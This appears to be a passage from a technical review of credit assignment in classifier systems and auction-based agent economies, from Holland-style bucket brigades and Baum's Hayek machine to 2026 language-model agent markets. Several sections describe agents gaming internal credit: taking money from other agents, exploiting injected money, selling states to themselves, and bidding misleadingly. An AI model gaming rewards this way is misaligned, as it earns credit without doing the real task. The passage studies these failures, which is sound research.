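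*Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) describes XCSF in the same way. Every rule has a fitness, a prediction error and an accuracy, and the output is a fitness-weighted average of the matching rules' predictions. Both papers combine XCSF with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which are neural networks that learn the function on each connection.

Other work concerns how rules describe the inputs they match. *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (2025) gives rule boundaries adjustable shapes, and the system in *Fuzzy-UCS Revisited* (2025) adapts the representation itself. *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (2025) proposes a new way to combine the rules' votes. It also cites a study that revisits strength-based fitness for classification, so the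 use of strength has not disappeared entirely.

In function approximation and classification, the training data supplies the correct answer right after each prediction, so two rules can't make each other look accurate by agreeing on a false value, as they can in a loop without reward. Success on these tasks is good evidence that accuracy-based fitness can find useful general rules, but it doesn't test whether accuracy still protects a system whose rules mostly predict one another's predictions.

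## What happened when conservation was enforced, and when it was broken on purpose?

XCS has no fixed supply of credit. Other researchers kept the supply fixed and tried to make it cover everything a learning system does, including the creation of new parts. Jürgen Schmidhuber described the earliest such designs, "prototypical self-referential associating learning mechanisms" (PSALMs), in a 1987 diploma thesis that drew partly on Eurisko.

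### Balanced books don't stop theft

Agents in a PSALM bid for the right to act, and the winners may receive external reward, much as in Holland's systems. But PSALM agents can also build, connect and modify other agents, and transfer credit between them. Schmidhuber wanted the system to learn how to assign credit as well as how to act. Kwee and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, call PSALMs the first systems to conserve total credit, meaning that the total could change only through external reward and consumption.

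That rule would have stopped H59 from creating Worth out of nothing, but not a heuristic that could take it from other accounts. Kwee and colleagues later pointed out that agents in the third version, PSALM3, may steal money and use it for a while without helping the system. Suppose a useless agent with 10 units takes 50 from a useful agent. The total hasn't changed, but the useless agent can now outbid agents that would have earned a reward.

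Kwee and colleagues describe no run in which this happened. The thesis contained only a few small experiments, and the computers of the time were too weak to show whether agents would learn to rewrite one another.

### Connection weight as money

Schmidhuber's 1989 neural network, in which connection weights serve as money, offers fewer opportunities for theft because a fixed formula, rather than the units, determines how weight moves. It is therefore a fairly clean test of whether conservation is enough for good learning, at least on small problems.

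In one task, the network had to report whether exactly one of two inputs was on. Over 20 runs, it first got all four input patterns right after an average of 619 presentations, but a few more rounds of training could ruin most of these solutions. To get 100 correct answers in a row, Schmidhuber had to present each pattern about 674 times, or roughly 2,700 presentations in all. With two hidden units instead of three, the network took about as long to find a first solution but never reached a stable one.

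Schmidhuber attributed the brittleness to close contests between units. The connections of a losing unit keep their weight, so a small gain on one pattern can make that unit wrongly win on another. This explanation is plausible because all weights started between 0.999 and 1.001, and an active connection gave up half a percent of its weight per step, which was more than the whole initial spread. He also remarked that nobody had proved that the bucket brigade must work, in his network or in Holland's systems.

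Schmidhuber's program learned to tell whether a point of light was moving left or right across five sensors in nine of ten runs. A recent reconstruction, cybertronai's *nbb-moving-light*, learned the task in nine of 30. According to its documentation, a likely reason for the gap is that the reconstruction always breaks ties in the same way. Its total weight also falls steadily during training, because payoffs don't replace all the weight it loses.

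### One owner for the whole world

Eric Baum, a researcher at the NEC Research Institute, kept conservation and added ownership. He named his system the Hayek machine after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that market prices combine knowledge that no single person has. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) introduced the first version. Baum and Durdanovic's account of the third version is the fullest.

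The machine treats the entire problem, such as a scrambled puzzle, as one piece of property and sells it in a series of auctions.

1. Each agent simulates its own program on the current state and calculates what the resulting state would be worth.
2. It bids that amount or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner and carries out its actions.
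4. It keeps any reward that these actions bring, and collects the winning bid of the next auction.

The first buyer has no previous owner to pay, so its money leaves the economy. An owner can avoid selling by outbidding everyone else at no cost, since it would be paying itself.

An agent with more than ten times the standard starting sum can also create a mutated copy of itself, paying the copy's starting sum from its own account. In return, the parent receives about a tenth of the child's profit, plus a small fixed payment. If the child's wealth falls below its starting sum, the program deletes the child and returns what is left to the parent. A small tax on every instruction an agent executes discourages slow agents.

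Baum and Durdanovic set the starting sum to the largest possible reward, so that a new agent could afford any sensible bid. Suppose this sum is 200, and a parent with 2,150 gives it to a new child. The child pays another agent 150 for a state that turns out to be worthless. The program deletes the child and returns its last 50 to the parent, which now has 2,000 and can't create another child until it earns more. The seller keeps the 150, so the parent bears the loss from a trade that conservation didn't prevent.

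In some runs, creation agents wrote the new programs and received part of the profit. An agent that modified an existing program had to share that income with whoever held the rights to the original. The machine itself recorded who had made what, whereas H59 got its credit by signing other heuristics' work. Baum and Durdanovic checked whether the creation agents had learned anything by replacing their products with random mutations. After a week of computing, the runs that kept the products did 30 to 50 percent better. But creation agents were slow to run, and the system did no better with them than the simpler version did without them.

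### The argument that newcomers must help

Baum's theory has three conditions: everything has an owner, every trade is voluntary, and money is conserved when agents trade. If the agents are also rational, meaning they make only profitable trades, a new agent can earn money only by increasing what the system as a whole receives from the world.

To see why, let V(s) be the total reward that the existing agents would earn from state s onwards. Suppose a newcomer wants to buy s, collect a reward r and leave the system in state s′.

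- The newcomer must pay at least V(s). The existing agents can earn that much from s, so they will keep raising their bids until they reach it.
- It can sell s′ for at most V(s′), because no existing agent will pay more than the state will bring in.

Its profit is therefore at most

r + V(s′) − V(s).

This is positive only if r + V(s′) is greater than V(s), so the system must earn more from s with the newcomer than it did without it.

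Each condition prevents a different problem. If nobody owned the reward, the newcomer could collect part of it without buying anything, as in the tragedy of the commons among classifiers. If trade were not voluntary, the newcomer could take the state for less than V(s), or take the money, as in PSALM3. Without conservation, the newcomer could receive more than the buyer pays.

Baum presented a general version of the result in a 1998 manifesto, whose abstract the Emergent Epistemology Salon reprinted in *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (2007). The abstract compares the result to the first theorem of welfare economics, which assumes ideal conditions and makes many assumptions about the people in the market. If these hold, a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off.

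### Where the argument needs rational agents

The first bullet point doesn't hold if existing agents bid too little, which is how the delivery robot's clumsy drop-off rule displaced a better one. A rational agent would have raised its bid, but a Hayek agent's bid comes from a fixed program, so the agent can't respond to a rival. The system has to wait for a mutated copy that acts like the displaced agent but bids more.

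The second fails if buyers pay too much. Then an agent can lead the system into a dead end and sell it at a profit.

Baum's answer is that other agents exploit the irrational ones until they go broke. This works well against overpaying, since a new agent that loses money on its first trade is removed at once, though one that has built up a large profit can overpay for longer. Exploitation works less well against underbidding, because an agent that bids too little stops winning but doesn't lose money on trades. The tax on its simulations slowly uses up its money, and meanwhile the system earns less than it could.

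The 1998 abstract states a result for rational agents, but only conjectures that an economy of ignorant agents can evolve towards it in a reasonable time. The experiments were supposed to support this conjecture.

### Two hundred blocks

Most of the experiments used a puzzle called Blocks World, which has four stacks of coloured blocks. The first stack is a template of n blocks, and the other three contain the same blocks in a random arrangement. The system may move one block at a time. It receives a reward of n if it copies the template onto the second stack and then announces that it is done, and nothing for partial success.

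The best run solved almost 90 percent of problems with 200-block templates in three colours. Hundreds of agents acted one after another, each carrying out tens of moves, and the only reward came at the end. This chain was much longer than is usual in classifier systems, which Baum and Durdanovic say rarely managed stable chains of more than a few rules. Training took about a week on a 450 MHz processor, and the trained system then solved a new problem in a few seconds.

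For comparison, Baum and Durdanovic trained a neural network to estimate the value of each position. It solved problems with up to eight blocks, but on an easier version of the task in which it received a signal when the stack was finished. Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs, solved at most 70 percent of three-block problems and 30 percent of four-block problems.

The 200-block result relied on a built-in function called NumCorrect, which counts how many blocks match the template from the bottom up. Most of the thousand or so agents bid an amount roughly proportional to this count, so a person had supplied the main information needed to set a good price. The neural network that reached eight blocks also had NumCorrect. Without it, the network reached four blocks and the Hayek machine about 50.

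The agents could also discover the function themselves. When Baum and Durdanovic added an instruction that picks one of two pieces of code at random, the agents consistently evolved the exact expression for NumCorrect, which gave the economy a basis for prices that had not been built in. The evolved version ran so slowly that a week of training reached only 20-block problems.

Rubik's cube was harder. With a reward for each piece in the right place, counted in a fixed order, the machine learned to place about 10 of the 20 movable pieces. In a different set-up that rewarded only complete solutions, it solved 80 percent of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40 percent of those scrambled with 30. All versions stopped improving after a few days. Baum and Durdanovic think the next useful sequence of moves was too long for mutation to find, a problem no payment rule would have fixed.

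### Prices have to rise along a chain

In Rush Hour, a commercial game, the player slides cars around a crowded grid until a marked car can leave. A chain of four agents solved puzzle 20 and earned a reward of 13. The agents' profits below, before taxes and payments to parents, are calculated from the bids that Baum and Durdanovic list.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
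| Second | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
| Third | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| Fourth | 13.74 | 13.00 | −0.74 |

The profits add up to 6.25, which is the reward of 13 minus the first agent's payment of 6.75, which no agent received. The fourth agent won the last two auctions, so its second payment went to itself. It overbid slightly and lost money on this puzzle, but made a profit on others.

Most agents in a long chain receive no reward from the world, so they stay solvent only if the agents that follow them bid more, on average, than they did. Baum pointed this out in 1996 for both his own machine and classifier systems. The classifier language can in principle express any computation, but nobody knows whether it still can when limited to stable chains.

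Because of this requirement, the first Hayek machine could solve large Blocks World problems only when it received a reward for partial progress, which lets an agent break even although its successor bids less. The third version managed without that reward, and NumCorrect helps explain how. To reach a buried block, the system often has to take apart a stack it has just built. NumCorrect counts only the unbroken run of correct blocks at the bottom, so removing everything above the first mistake doesn't lower the count. Prices can therefore hold steady while the stack is taken apart and rise again afterwards.

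### Creating money

In some runs, Baum and Durdanovic then broke conservation on purpose by adding money to the economy, for example by giving it to new agents. They report that the system immediately learned to exploit the new source of money and that cooperation on the real problem disappeared. The same thing happened more than once by accident, when a bug in the program created money.

The child that paid 150 for a worthless state suggests how this could work. If its 200 had come from outside, nobody would have lost anything. The parent could have kept producing equally bad children, and agents that specialised in selling them worthless states would have prospered without limit. Somers (2010), in *Compuchemical Economies*, quotes Baum's explanation from *What Is Thought?* that real problems take a lot of work to solve, so evolution will find "any loophole to earn money more simply".

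This is the most direct evidence that creating money leads to internal reward hacking, but it is thinly documented. The 2000 paper cites Baum's 1996 paper for the runs with outside money and doesn't itself report how many runs there were, how much money entered, which agents collected it or how far performance fell. It doesn't describe the bugs either. The accidents are persuasive in that nobody designed them to make a point, but they don't show whether a small leak of money into the economy would be as bad as a large one. The payment rule in Cliff and Ross's version of ZCS created credit on some steps, and their program still learned Wilson's mazes about as well as his did.

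### Losing money

The tax breaks conservation by removing credit from the economy. Baum and Durdanovic found no clear difference between taxes of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ per instruction, but at higher rates the economy never got started.

These small rates can add up because every agent that simulates its program pays, including those that lose the auction. Suppose 1,000 agents each execute 50 instructions per auction, and a problem takes 100 auctions, for a total of 5 million instructions. The tax comes to 5 at a rate of 10⁻⁶, 50 at 10⁻⁵ and 500 at 10⁻⁴. If solving the problem earns 100, the tax at the highest rate removes five times as much money as the reward adds. The economy then runs out of money even if it solves every problem.

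A leak of credit doesn't always make the market fail, however. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar market in which the agents are language models with different instructions, and each pays a periodic rent. With ten times the rent, average accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell only from 43.9 to 41.8 percent, although the best run fell from 57 to 47 percent. The effect seems to depend on how large the drain is relative to the income from rewards.

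### Drawing the winner at random

The best documented violation concerns property rights. Baum and Durdanovic changed only how the Hayek machine chose the winner of each auction, drawing it at random with probabilities proportional to the bids, a procedure they took from ZCS. These runs never solved problems of more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

They count this as a violation because an owner can no longer keep its property by outbidding everyone else. Money was still conserved, so if their reading is right, the experiment shows that conservation is not enough without property rights.

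But the machine could have failed for a simpler reason, even if no agent had ever profited at another's expense. Suppose 1,000 agents take part, and the best bids 50 while the others each bid 45. The best agent wins every auction under the normal rule, but only about one in 900 under the random draw. Mistakes also accumulate over a long problem. Even if the draw picked a suitable agent 99 percent of the time, a chain of 100 auctions would finish without a mistake only 37 percent of the time.

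ZCS can work with a random draw because it first groups its rules by action, which leaves eight options in Wilson's mazes instead of a thousand. The random draw is the only violation of property rights for which Baum and Durdanovic give a result. A better test would have kept the highest-bidder rule and let agents take money from one another.

### The attempt to reproduce Hayek4

Conservation and property rights stayed the same across the versions of the Hayek machine, but the language the agents were written in changed, and performance varied enormously with it. The second version used a language resembling machine code. *Toward Code Evolution By Artificial Economies*, an earlier paper by Baum and Durdanovic, reports that this version evolved programs for Blocks World and outperformed their hill-climbing program. By 2000 they called the language ineffective and incomprehensible. For the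 fourth version, they switched to rules that rewrite strings of symbols, and they reported that this version found a general solution for stacks of any height.

Kwee and colleagues rebuilt this fourth version, Hayek4, in 2001 and found it hard to reproduce. Several settings needed tuning, and making the system stable "still seems to remain an art". Their version usually found reliable solutions to small problems, but it typically got stuck at a stack height of about 5 and never found the general solution.

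They then put in the five rules of Baum and Durdanovic's general solution by hand. With no new agents allowed, the economy reached stacks of 20 within 800 problems and 30 within 1,000, so the payments could support a good solution once it existed. When they let agents produce unmutated children, progress slowed sharply. They suspected the rule for newcomers' bids, under which a new agent bids slightly more than the current highest bidder and therefore always wins. That rule gives every newcomer a trial, but it also interrupts a working chain, however good the chain is.

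This doesn't refute the original result, because Kwee and colleagues changed several things, any of which might have mattered. They gave each agent a single rule where the original allowed several, fixed the reward at 100 regardless of problem size, and added another way to update bids. Still, Baum and Durdanovic had described their third version as largely robust to its settings, and an independent group couldn't get comparable results from its successor.

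After about 1,000 trials, the rebuilt machine did learn a small task that requires one bit of memory. It starts on the left or right side of a tiny maze and has to reach food in the middle. Two positions on the way look identical but call for opposite moves, so it must record which side it is on. By the time it had learned this, its population had grown to 1,000 or more agents and then shrunk to eight, all bidding exactly the reward of 100.

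The solution included an odd detour. The only agent that moved north from the start required the memory bit to be 1. If the bit was 0 on the left side, another agent first set it to 1, the northbound agent moved, and a third agent set it back to 0 before the position where it mattered. Kwee and colleagues put this down to incomplete generalisation, since a northbound agent that ignored the bit would have made the detour unnecessary. But the prices also did little to discourage the detour. Every bid was 100, so each agent in it paid 100, received 100, and lost only the small tax on computation.

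## Which auction rules keep internal prices honest?

In the Hayek machine, an agent's bid came from a fixed program, so a good agent that bid too little could lose to a worse one. Agents that learn to bid can correct such mistakes. They can also learn to bid misleadingly, and whether that is profitable depends on the rules of the auction. Here, an internal price is honest if it equals the discounted external reward that the system can still earn from the state being sold. Conserving credit doesn't guarantee honest prices, because two agents that sell to each other in a loop can trade at any price without creating credit.

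### First-price and second-price auctions

Suppose the delivery robot has opened the door and two agents bid for the right to act next. One would earn 10 from there and the other 7. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If the better agent bids 10, it breaks even, but if it bids 7.1, it still wins and keeps 2.9. It therefore gains by bidding less than the state is worth to it, which is called shading. The best amount of shading depends on what the rival will bid. Holland's bucket brigade and the Hayek machine both charge the winner its own bid.

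In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction after William Vickrey, who analysed it in 1961, the winner pays the second-highest bid. The better agent, which values the purchase at 10, does best to bid 10 whatever its rival bids. If the rival bids 7, the agent pays 7 whether it bids 7.1, 10 or 50. Bidding below 10 doesn't reduce what it pays and risks losing a profitable purchase. Bidding above 10 changes the result only if the rival also bids above 10, and then the agent wins at a loss.

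A credit economy also needs a rule for what the seller receives. Chang and colleagues compared three payment schemes, illustrated below for two agents that bid 10 and 7.

| Scheme | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | 10 | 10 | The buyer gains by bidding less |
| Plain Vickrey | 7 | 10 | The trade creates 3 |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | 7 | 7 | The seller gets less than the state is worth |

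Each scheme lacks something that the other two have. Chang and colleagues address this by putting two copies of every agent into the system. The honest bids are then 10, 10, 7 and 7. Because the two highest are equal, all three schemes charge the buyer 10 and pay the seller 10.

### Why every agent needs a duplicate

In Chang and colleagues' systems, each agent can perform one action, such as moving right, and bids in every state for the chance to do so. Under plain Vickrey, the winner's profit is

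reward + γ × highest bid in the next state − second-highest bid in this state.

If all the other agents bid honestly everywhere, the highest bid in the next state equals the most the system can earn from there, so the first two terms add up to the true value of the winner's action. As in any second-price auction, the agent does best to bid exactly that amount, so honest bidding is a Nash equilibrium. It also makes the system act optimally, because the best action attracts the highest bid.

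The argument so far doesn't require duplicates, but without them the seller may receive more than the buyer pays, and the difference has to come from outside the economy. With duplicates, the price at this equilibrium equals the winning bid, so payments balance apart from the discount.

But there can be other equilibria, and some are bad. Chang and colleagues give the example of two agents whose actions are worth 1 and 2, but who bid 100 and 0. The first agent wins, pays 0 and profits by 1. To displace it, the second would have to bid more than 100 and pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither can gain by changing its bid alone, so the worse agent keeps acting. Under plain Vickrey, the agent that sold the state to the winner collects 100, although the winner pays 0.

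Duplicates make this bad equilibrium less likely, though they don't rule it out in theory. If a copy of the first agent also bid 0, bids of 100 and 0 would be as stable as before. In Chang and colleagues' program, both copies share one neural network, which outputs a range of likely bids from which each copy draws its own. Sharing helps because if the network learned to bid far too much, both copies would do so, the winner would pay an inflated price for something worth 1, and training would then push the bids down. Chang and colleagues also tried giving the copies separate networks and found little difference in overall performance, so in practice the learning process seems to avoid the bad equilibrium more often than the theory requires.

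The first test of the bids used a one-step task with four actions, worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In each round the program left out some agents at random, so every agent had a chance to win. With duplicates of each agent, the agents in a second-price auction learned bids close to these values. Without duplicates, the bids were more spread out, because the best agent pays the same for any bid above its nearest rival's and so has no reason to bid 0.8 rather than 0.95. This is harmless in a one-step task, where no agent sells the resulting state to another.

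### Six states in a row

The harm appears in an environment called Chain, which has six states in a row. The system starts at the left end and can move left or right. Its only reward is 0.8 for reaching the right end, and the episode stops after 20 steps if it hasn't got there. Five moves to the right are enough, but the first four bring no reward, so the agents that make them depend on internal payments.

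Chang and colleagues ran each payment scheme with and without duplicates.

| Scheme | Without duplicates | With duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Bids fall to nearly zero | Payments carry the reward back along the chain |
| Plain Vickrey | Bids are roughly right, but left outbids right | Left still outbids right |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Bids fall to nearly zero | The same as the bucket brigade, with bids closer to the true values |

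None of the systems without duplicates found the best policy. The credit-conserving scheme with duplicates learned it from the least experience.

Plain Vickrey fails because small errors can reverse the agents' order. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Chang and colleagues used, moving right from the fourth state is worth 0.792 and moving left is worth 0.776, because the system can turn round and lose only two steps. If the seller of the third state receives just over 2 percent too much, moving left looks better. Duplicates don't prevent this, because the two copies draw their bids separately and the bids almost never match. The seller receives the higher bid but the buyer pays only the lower one, so nearly every sale creates a little credit. The system can then move back and forth until time runs out.

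The collapse under credit-conserving Vickrey has a different cause. Without duplicates, each state has only two bidders, so its price is the lower bid. In the state next to the goal, the right-moving agent would pay up to 0.8 but pays only the left-moving agent's bid. The left-moving agent earns no reward there, so it bids at most 0.99 times the price it can get for the state to the left. The lower bid in every other state is likewise at most 0.99 times the price of a neighbouring state. These limits can all hold only if every price is zero. The last agent therefore keeps the entire 0.8, and the agents that brought the system to that state receive nothing.

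The bucket brigade produces much the same result through a different mechanism. The last agent pays its own bid and has no serious rival, so it learns to bid almost nothing.

A second right-moving agent changes this, because it too would pay up to 0.8 for the state next to the goal. The price rises towards 0.8, so the agent that sells that state can pay nearly as much for the one before it. Conservation kept prices from inflating in these experiments, but preventing them from falling to zero also required competition between buyers.

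### An agent that sells to itself

In Duality, another of Chang and colleagues' environments, a conserved economy settles on the wrong behaviour even though every agent bids honestly. The environment is effectively two rooms side by side. Moving between them earns 0.5 in either direction. Moving right in the right-hand room leaves the system where it is and earns 0.3. Moving left from the left-hand room leads to endless penalties. The best policy is to go back and forth between the rooms, which earns 0.5 per step.

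Without duplicates, there is one left-moving agent and one right-moving agent. In the left-hand room, the left-moving agent bids 0 to avoid the penalties, so under credit-conserving Vickrey its rival wins that room and pays 0. Because selling the left-hand room earns nothing, the left-moving agent bids only the 0.5 it would earn immediately in the right-hand room.

The right-moving agent can earn 0.3 by staying put and then sell the room to itself for 0.5, the price its rival's bid sets. With a discount of 0.99, staying is worth about 0.8, so the agent outbids its rival every time. The system stays in the right-hand room and earns 0.3 per step. The payments balance, since most of them go from the agent to itself.

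When each agent has a duplicate, two right-moving agents compete for the left-hand room, and the winner pays what the room is worth. The left-moving agent can then sell the room at that price, so it bases its own bid on what it expects to receive. Chang and colleagues found that the system learned to earn more with duplicates than without them.

### What happens with a single buyer

A winner that pays exactly what it will receive makes no profit. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) object in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that nobody would enter an agent in such a market or let a competitor copy it. This matters if the agents have different owners, but inside a single learning system the designer can copy every agent. Zero profit is still a problem there if agents pay for offspring from their earnings, as they did in the Hayek machine, because a useful agent would have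 no more to spend than a mediocre one.

Gemp and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, therefore studied markets in which several similar but not identical agents compete. They began with a simulated network of translators, each of which translates between one pair of languages at some cost. A task earns $1 when the text reaches its target language. Translating directly from French to English costs $0.50, while going through Spanish costs $0.02.

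With one agent for each translation, some states have only one possible buyer. Spanish text, for instance, can only be translated into English. Under credit-conserving Vickrey, the Spanish-to-English agent has no rival and pays nothing, so the French-to-Spanish agent that produced the text receives nothing. In a first-price auction, the only buyer learns to bid as little as possible, with the same result. The French-to-Spanish agent can't cover its costs and goes bankrupt. Each bankruptcy can leave an earlier state with a single buyer, so the failure spreads backwards until the whole market collapses.

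A plain Vickrey auction pays the seller the right amount only if the platform running it supplies the money. The Spanish-to-English agent bids its true value of $0.88 and pays nothing, but the seller is owed $0.88. A single sale therefore needs a subsidy almost as large as the reward for the whole task.

The market recovered when Gemp and colleagues put several agents on each translation, with costs up to 50 percent above or below the standard cost. It then found the cheapest route from French to Korean, which goes through Spanish and English and costs $0.04. Two competitors weren't always enough, because one of the four bidding methods drew its bid at random around its estimate of the rival's bid. Even with a perfect estimate, the better agent lost half the time. With four competitors, all the methods succeeded.

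After this test, Gemp and colleagues chose the first-price auction for their other experiments. It conserves credit without a subsidy, and an agent that is slightly better than its rivals can profit by shading its bid, which means bidding less than the state is worth to it. But the shading compounds along a chain of sales. Suppose each buyer pays 80 percent of what a state is worth to it and the last agent earns 100. The last sale brings 80, the one before it 64, and the fifth from the end only about 33. An agent with costs of 40 there would go bankrupt, although its work was worth far more.

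*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that shading often does little damage. It analyses auctions in which AI agents bid for individual user requests. If several bidders usually value a request at more than some share of the best possible result, competition limits the loss from choosing the wrong agent, and that loss can shrink to zero as the share rises. The result is reassuring about which agent wins but less informative about long chains, where the right agent can win every auction and still pay its supplier too little.

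### Learning to bid on the News Market

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) point out in *MarketBench* that market mechanisms work when agents can price their own costs and constraints accurately. Gemp and colleagues say that language models are poor judges of both their costs and their chances of success. They left the language models unchanged and trained a small separate network to set each agent's bids.

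The main test, the News Market, consists of questions about fictional companies and products. The evidence is spread across four collections: an encyclopedia, news reports, social media and medical journals. Two agents compete to search each collection, one with narrow queries and the other with broad ones. A sales agent buys the accumulated evidence and writes the answer.

| Method | Questions answered correctly | Cost per question |
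|---|---|---|
| One agent, same small model | 48.4% | 0.035¢ |
| One agent, larger model | 78.8% | 1.060¢ |
| Market, bids adjusted after wins and losses | 73.4% | 0.102¢ |
| Market, bids trained by standard reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 0.053¢ |

The market with the better bidding method came close to the larger model at about a tenth of the cost. This result wasn't due to the auction alone, because the agents based their bids on ratings from a separate language model. At each step, that model rated how useful every agent would be, from 0 to 10. It was instructed to rate the sales agent 0 or 1 while important facts were missing. As with NumCorrect in the Hayek machine, a person had supplied much of the information needed to set a good price.

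The last row of the table is more instructive for designing a credit economy. Both markets used a first-price auction with balanced payments, but one did worse than a single agent. They differed in how the agents learned to bid. The successful method, mirror descent, estimates a state's value separately and then bids below that estimate, widening the gap a little after each win and narrowing it a little after each loss.

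The other method, PPO, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each result with the agent's average profit. Suppose an agent has been making 0.3 per step and its rivals start to bid more. If it tries a higher bid and still loses, its profit of 0 is below average, so PPO lowers the bid. If the higher bid wins but leaves a profit of only 0.1, that is also below average, and PPO again lowers the bid. The agent therefore keeps lowering its bids when it should be raising them.

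Chang and colleagues had also trained their agents with PPO, so it can work in such markets. It worked again in Gemp and colleagues' test on olympiad mathematics, where agents bid either to keep improving a solution or to submit it. The auction got 74.8 percent of the problems right, compared with 72.6 percent for a language model told to decide when to stop. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two documents, the market with mirror descent scored 85.0 percent, about the same as a single agent's 84.8 percent, and cost about eight times as much.

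### Economy of Minds and fixed bids

In the market that Qi and colleagues call Economy of Minds, agents don't learn to bid at all. They all share one language model, and each agent's instructions describe when it should step in and what it should do. Among the agents that are willing to act, the one with the highest bid wins, and the balances change as follows:

winner's wealth ← winner's wealth − bid + reward,

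previous winner's wealth ← previous winner's wealth + bid.

The first winner's payment leaves the economy, as in the Hayek machine, and so does the rent that every agent pays. The program replaces agents that run out of money with altered versions of rich agents or corrected versions of failed ones.

A new agent gets its bid the first time it is willing to act. The bid is slightly more than the best competing bid, as in Hayek4, and never changes afterwards. If the newcomer has bid too much, it loses money and disappears. If a profitable agent has bid too little, one of its offspring will eventually outbid it. Qi and colleagues also tried bids chosen by the language model, a single bid for all agents, and bids proportional to wealth, as in Holland's systems. Fixed bids worked best, which they connect with Baum's observation that adaptive bids can produce speculative bubbles.

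They prove that, under certain conditions, the highest surviving bid for a recurring situation ends up just below what the best agent can expect to receive there. The conditions include stable payoffs and a steady chance that a nearly optimal agent will appear. But what the agent receives includes the next agent's bid, so if the next agent bids too much, the earlier bid rises towards the inflated amount. The theorem therefore shows that bids match market prices but leaves open whether those prices are honest.

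An agent with a fixed bid also pays the same price for situations of different value. Suppose it steps in equally often in two situations, one worth 90 to it and the other worth 10. If it bids 50, the most it can afford on average, a supplier of only the poor situations receives 50 for something worth 10, while a supplier of only the good ones receives 50 for something worth 90. This is another form of the problem of overgeneral rules.

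New agents also start with an endowment. The published training procedure doesn't deduct it from the parent's account, whereas the Hayek machine did. The endowment therefore looks like the kind of outside money that destroyed cooperation in Baum and Durdanovic's runs. Qi and colleagues' program has a partial safeguard. If an agent goes bankrupt during an episode, the program deletes it, resets the other agents' balances and reruns the episode, so an agent that sold the bankrupt one a worthless state doesn't keep the payment. The program does this up to a set number of times.

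The safeguard doesn't cover losses from earlier episodes. Suppose a newcomer starts with 100 and pays 51 for a worthless state, which leaves it with 49. In the next episode it pays 51 again and goes bankrupt, and the program cancels only that second payment. The seller keeps the first 51, all of which came from the newcomer's endowment. Rent removes such gains over time, but nobody has measured how large they are. Qi and colleagues varied the rent and the reward in their experiments, but not the endowment.

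The headline result is a rise from 15.9 to 57.0 percent on MATH, a collection of competition math problems, using the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The starting score was low because the agents began as planners, executors and verifiers that could write only short passages. A single agent using the same model with no length limit scores 51.9 percent. The 57.0 percent came from the best run, and the average across runs was 43.9 percent, which is lower than the single agent's score.

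The economy was fairly sensitive to the supply of money. Cutting rewards to a fifth lowered average accuracy on MATH to 39.0 percent, and quadrupling them lowered it to 40.9 percent. Using a set of questions about company finances, Qi and colleagues tested the system with whole parts removed.

| Version | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
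| No copying of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No correction of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Single agent with all the tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |

The test had only 20 questions, so removing the auction lowered the score by less than one correct answer on average. Leaving failed agents uncorrected lowered it by more than five. Most of the improvement seems to have come from rewriting the agents' instructions, although wealth determined which ones to rewrite.

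### Paying back a share of the reward

*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses internal payments to train the language models themselves. In the main task, three agents share control of one Minecraft character that has to make an iron pickaxe, with one agent gathering wood, one mining and one crafting. Before each turn, every agent bids 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The highest bidder acts, and its bid is the share of its income it will pay to the agent that acted before it.

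The program works out the payments at the end of the episode, starting from the last turn. If r is the reward on turn t and b the winning bid, the value that reaches the agent and the credit that it keeps are

vₜ = rₜ + bₜ₊₁vₜ₊₁ and cₜ = (1 − bₜ)vₜ.

Nothing follows the last turn, so its value is just its reward. Suppose three turns lead to a single reward of 10.

| Turn | Winning bid | Value | Credit kept | Passed back |
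|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 8 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.64 | 2.56 |

The credits add up to 7.44. The missing 2.56 is the share that the first agent passed back, which the program discards because no agent acted earlier. To see that this always holds, put the first equation into the second:

cₜ = rₜ + bₜ₊₁vₜ₊₁ − bₜvₜ.

The share that one agent gives up appears with a minus sign on its own turn and with a plus sign on the turn before. When we add up all the turns, only the first agent's share has no partner:

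c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) − b₁v₁.

If rewards aren't negative, the agents together can't receive more credit than the episode earned. Agents don't accumulate this credit as wealth. The program subtracts each agent's average credit from the credit for each of its turns and uses the result to make that agent's better actions more likely.

If agents learned their bids from this credit, they would have a reason to bid low and keep more. Xu and colleagues avoid this by training the bids only on external reward. For some turns, the program restores the game to an earlier moment, lowers the winner's bid until the runner-up wins, and plays on to the end. It then compares how much reward the two versions earned from that point and trains the original winner towards the bid that led to more. This directly tests whether an agent helped, but it requires an environment that the program can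 rewind, and Xu and colleagues note that extending it to irreversible real-world actions remains an open problem. The method also teaches an agent only about turns that it won, so an agent that bids too low has few chances to learn to bid higher.

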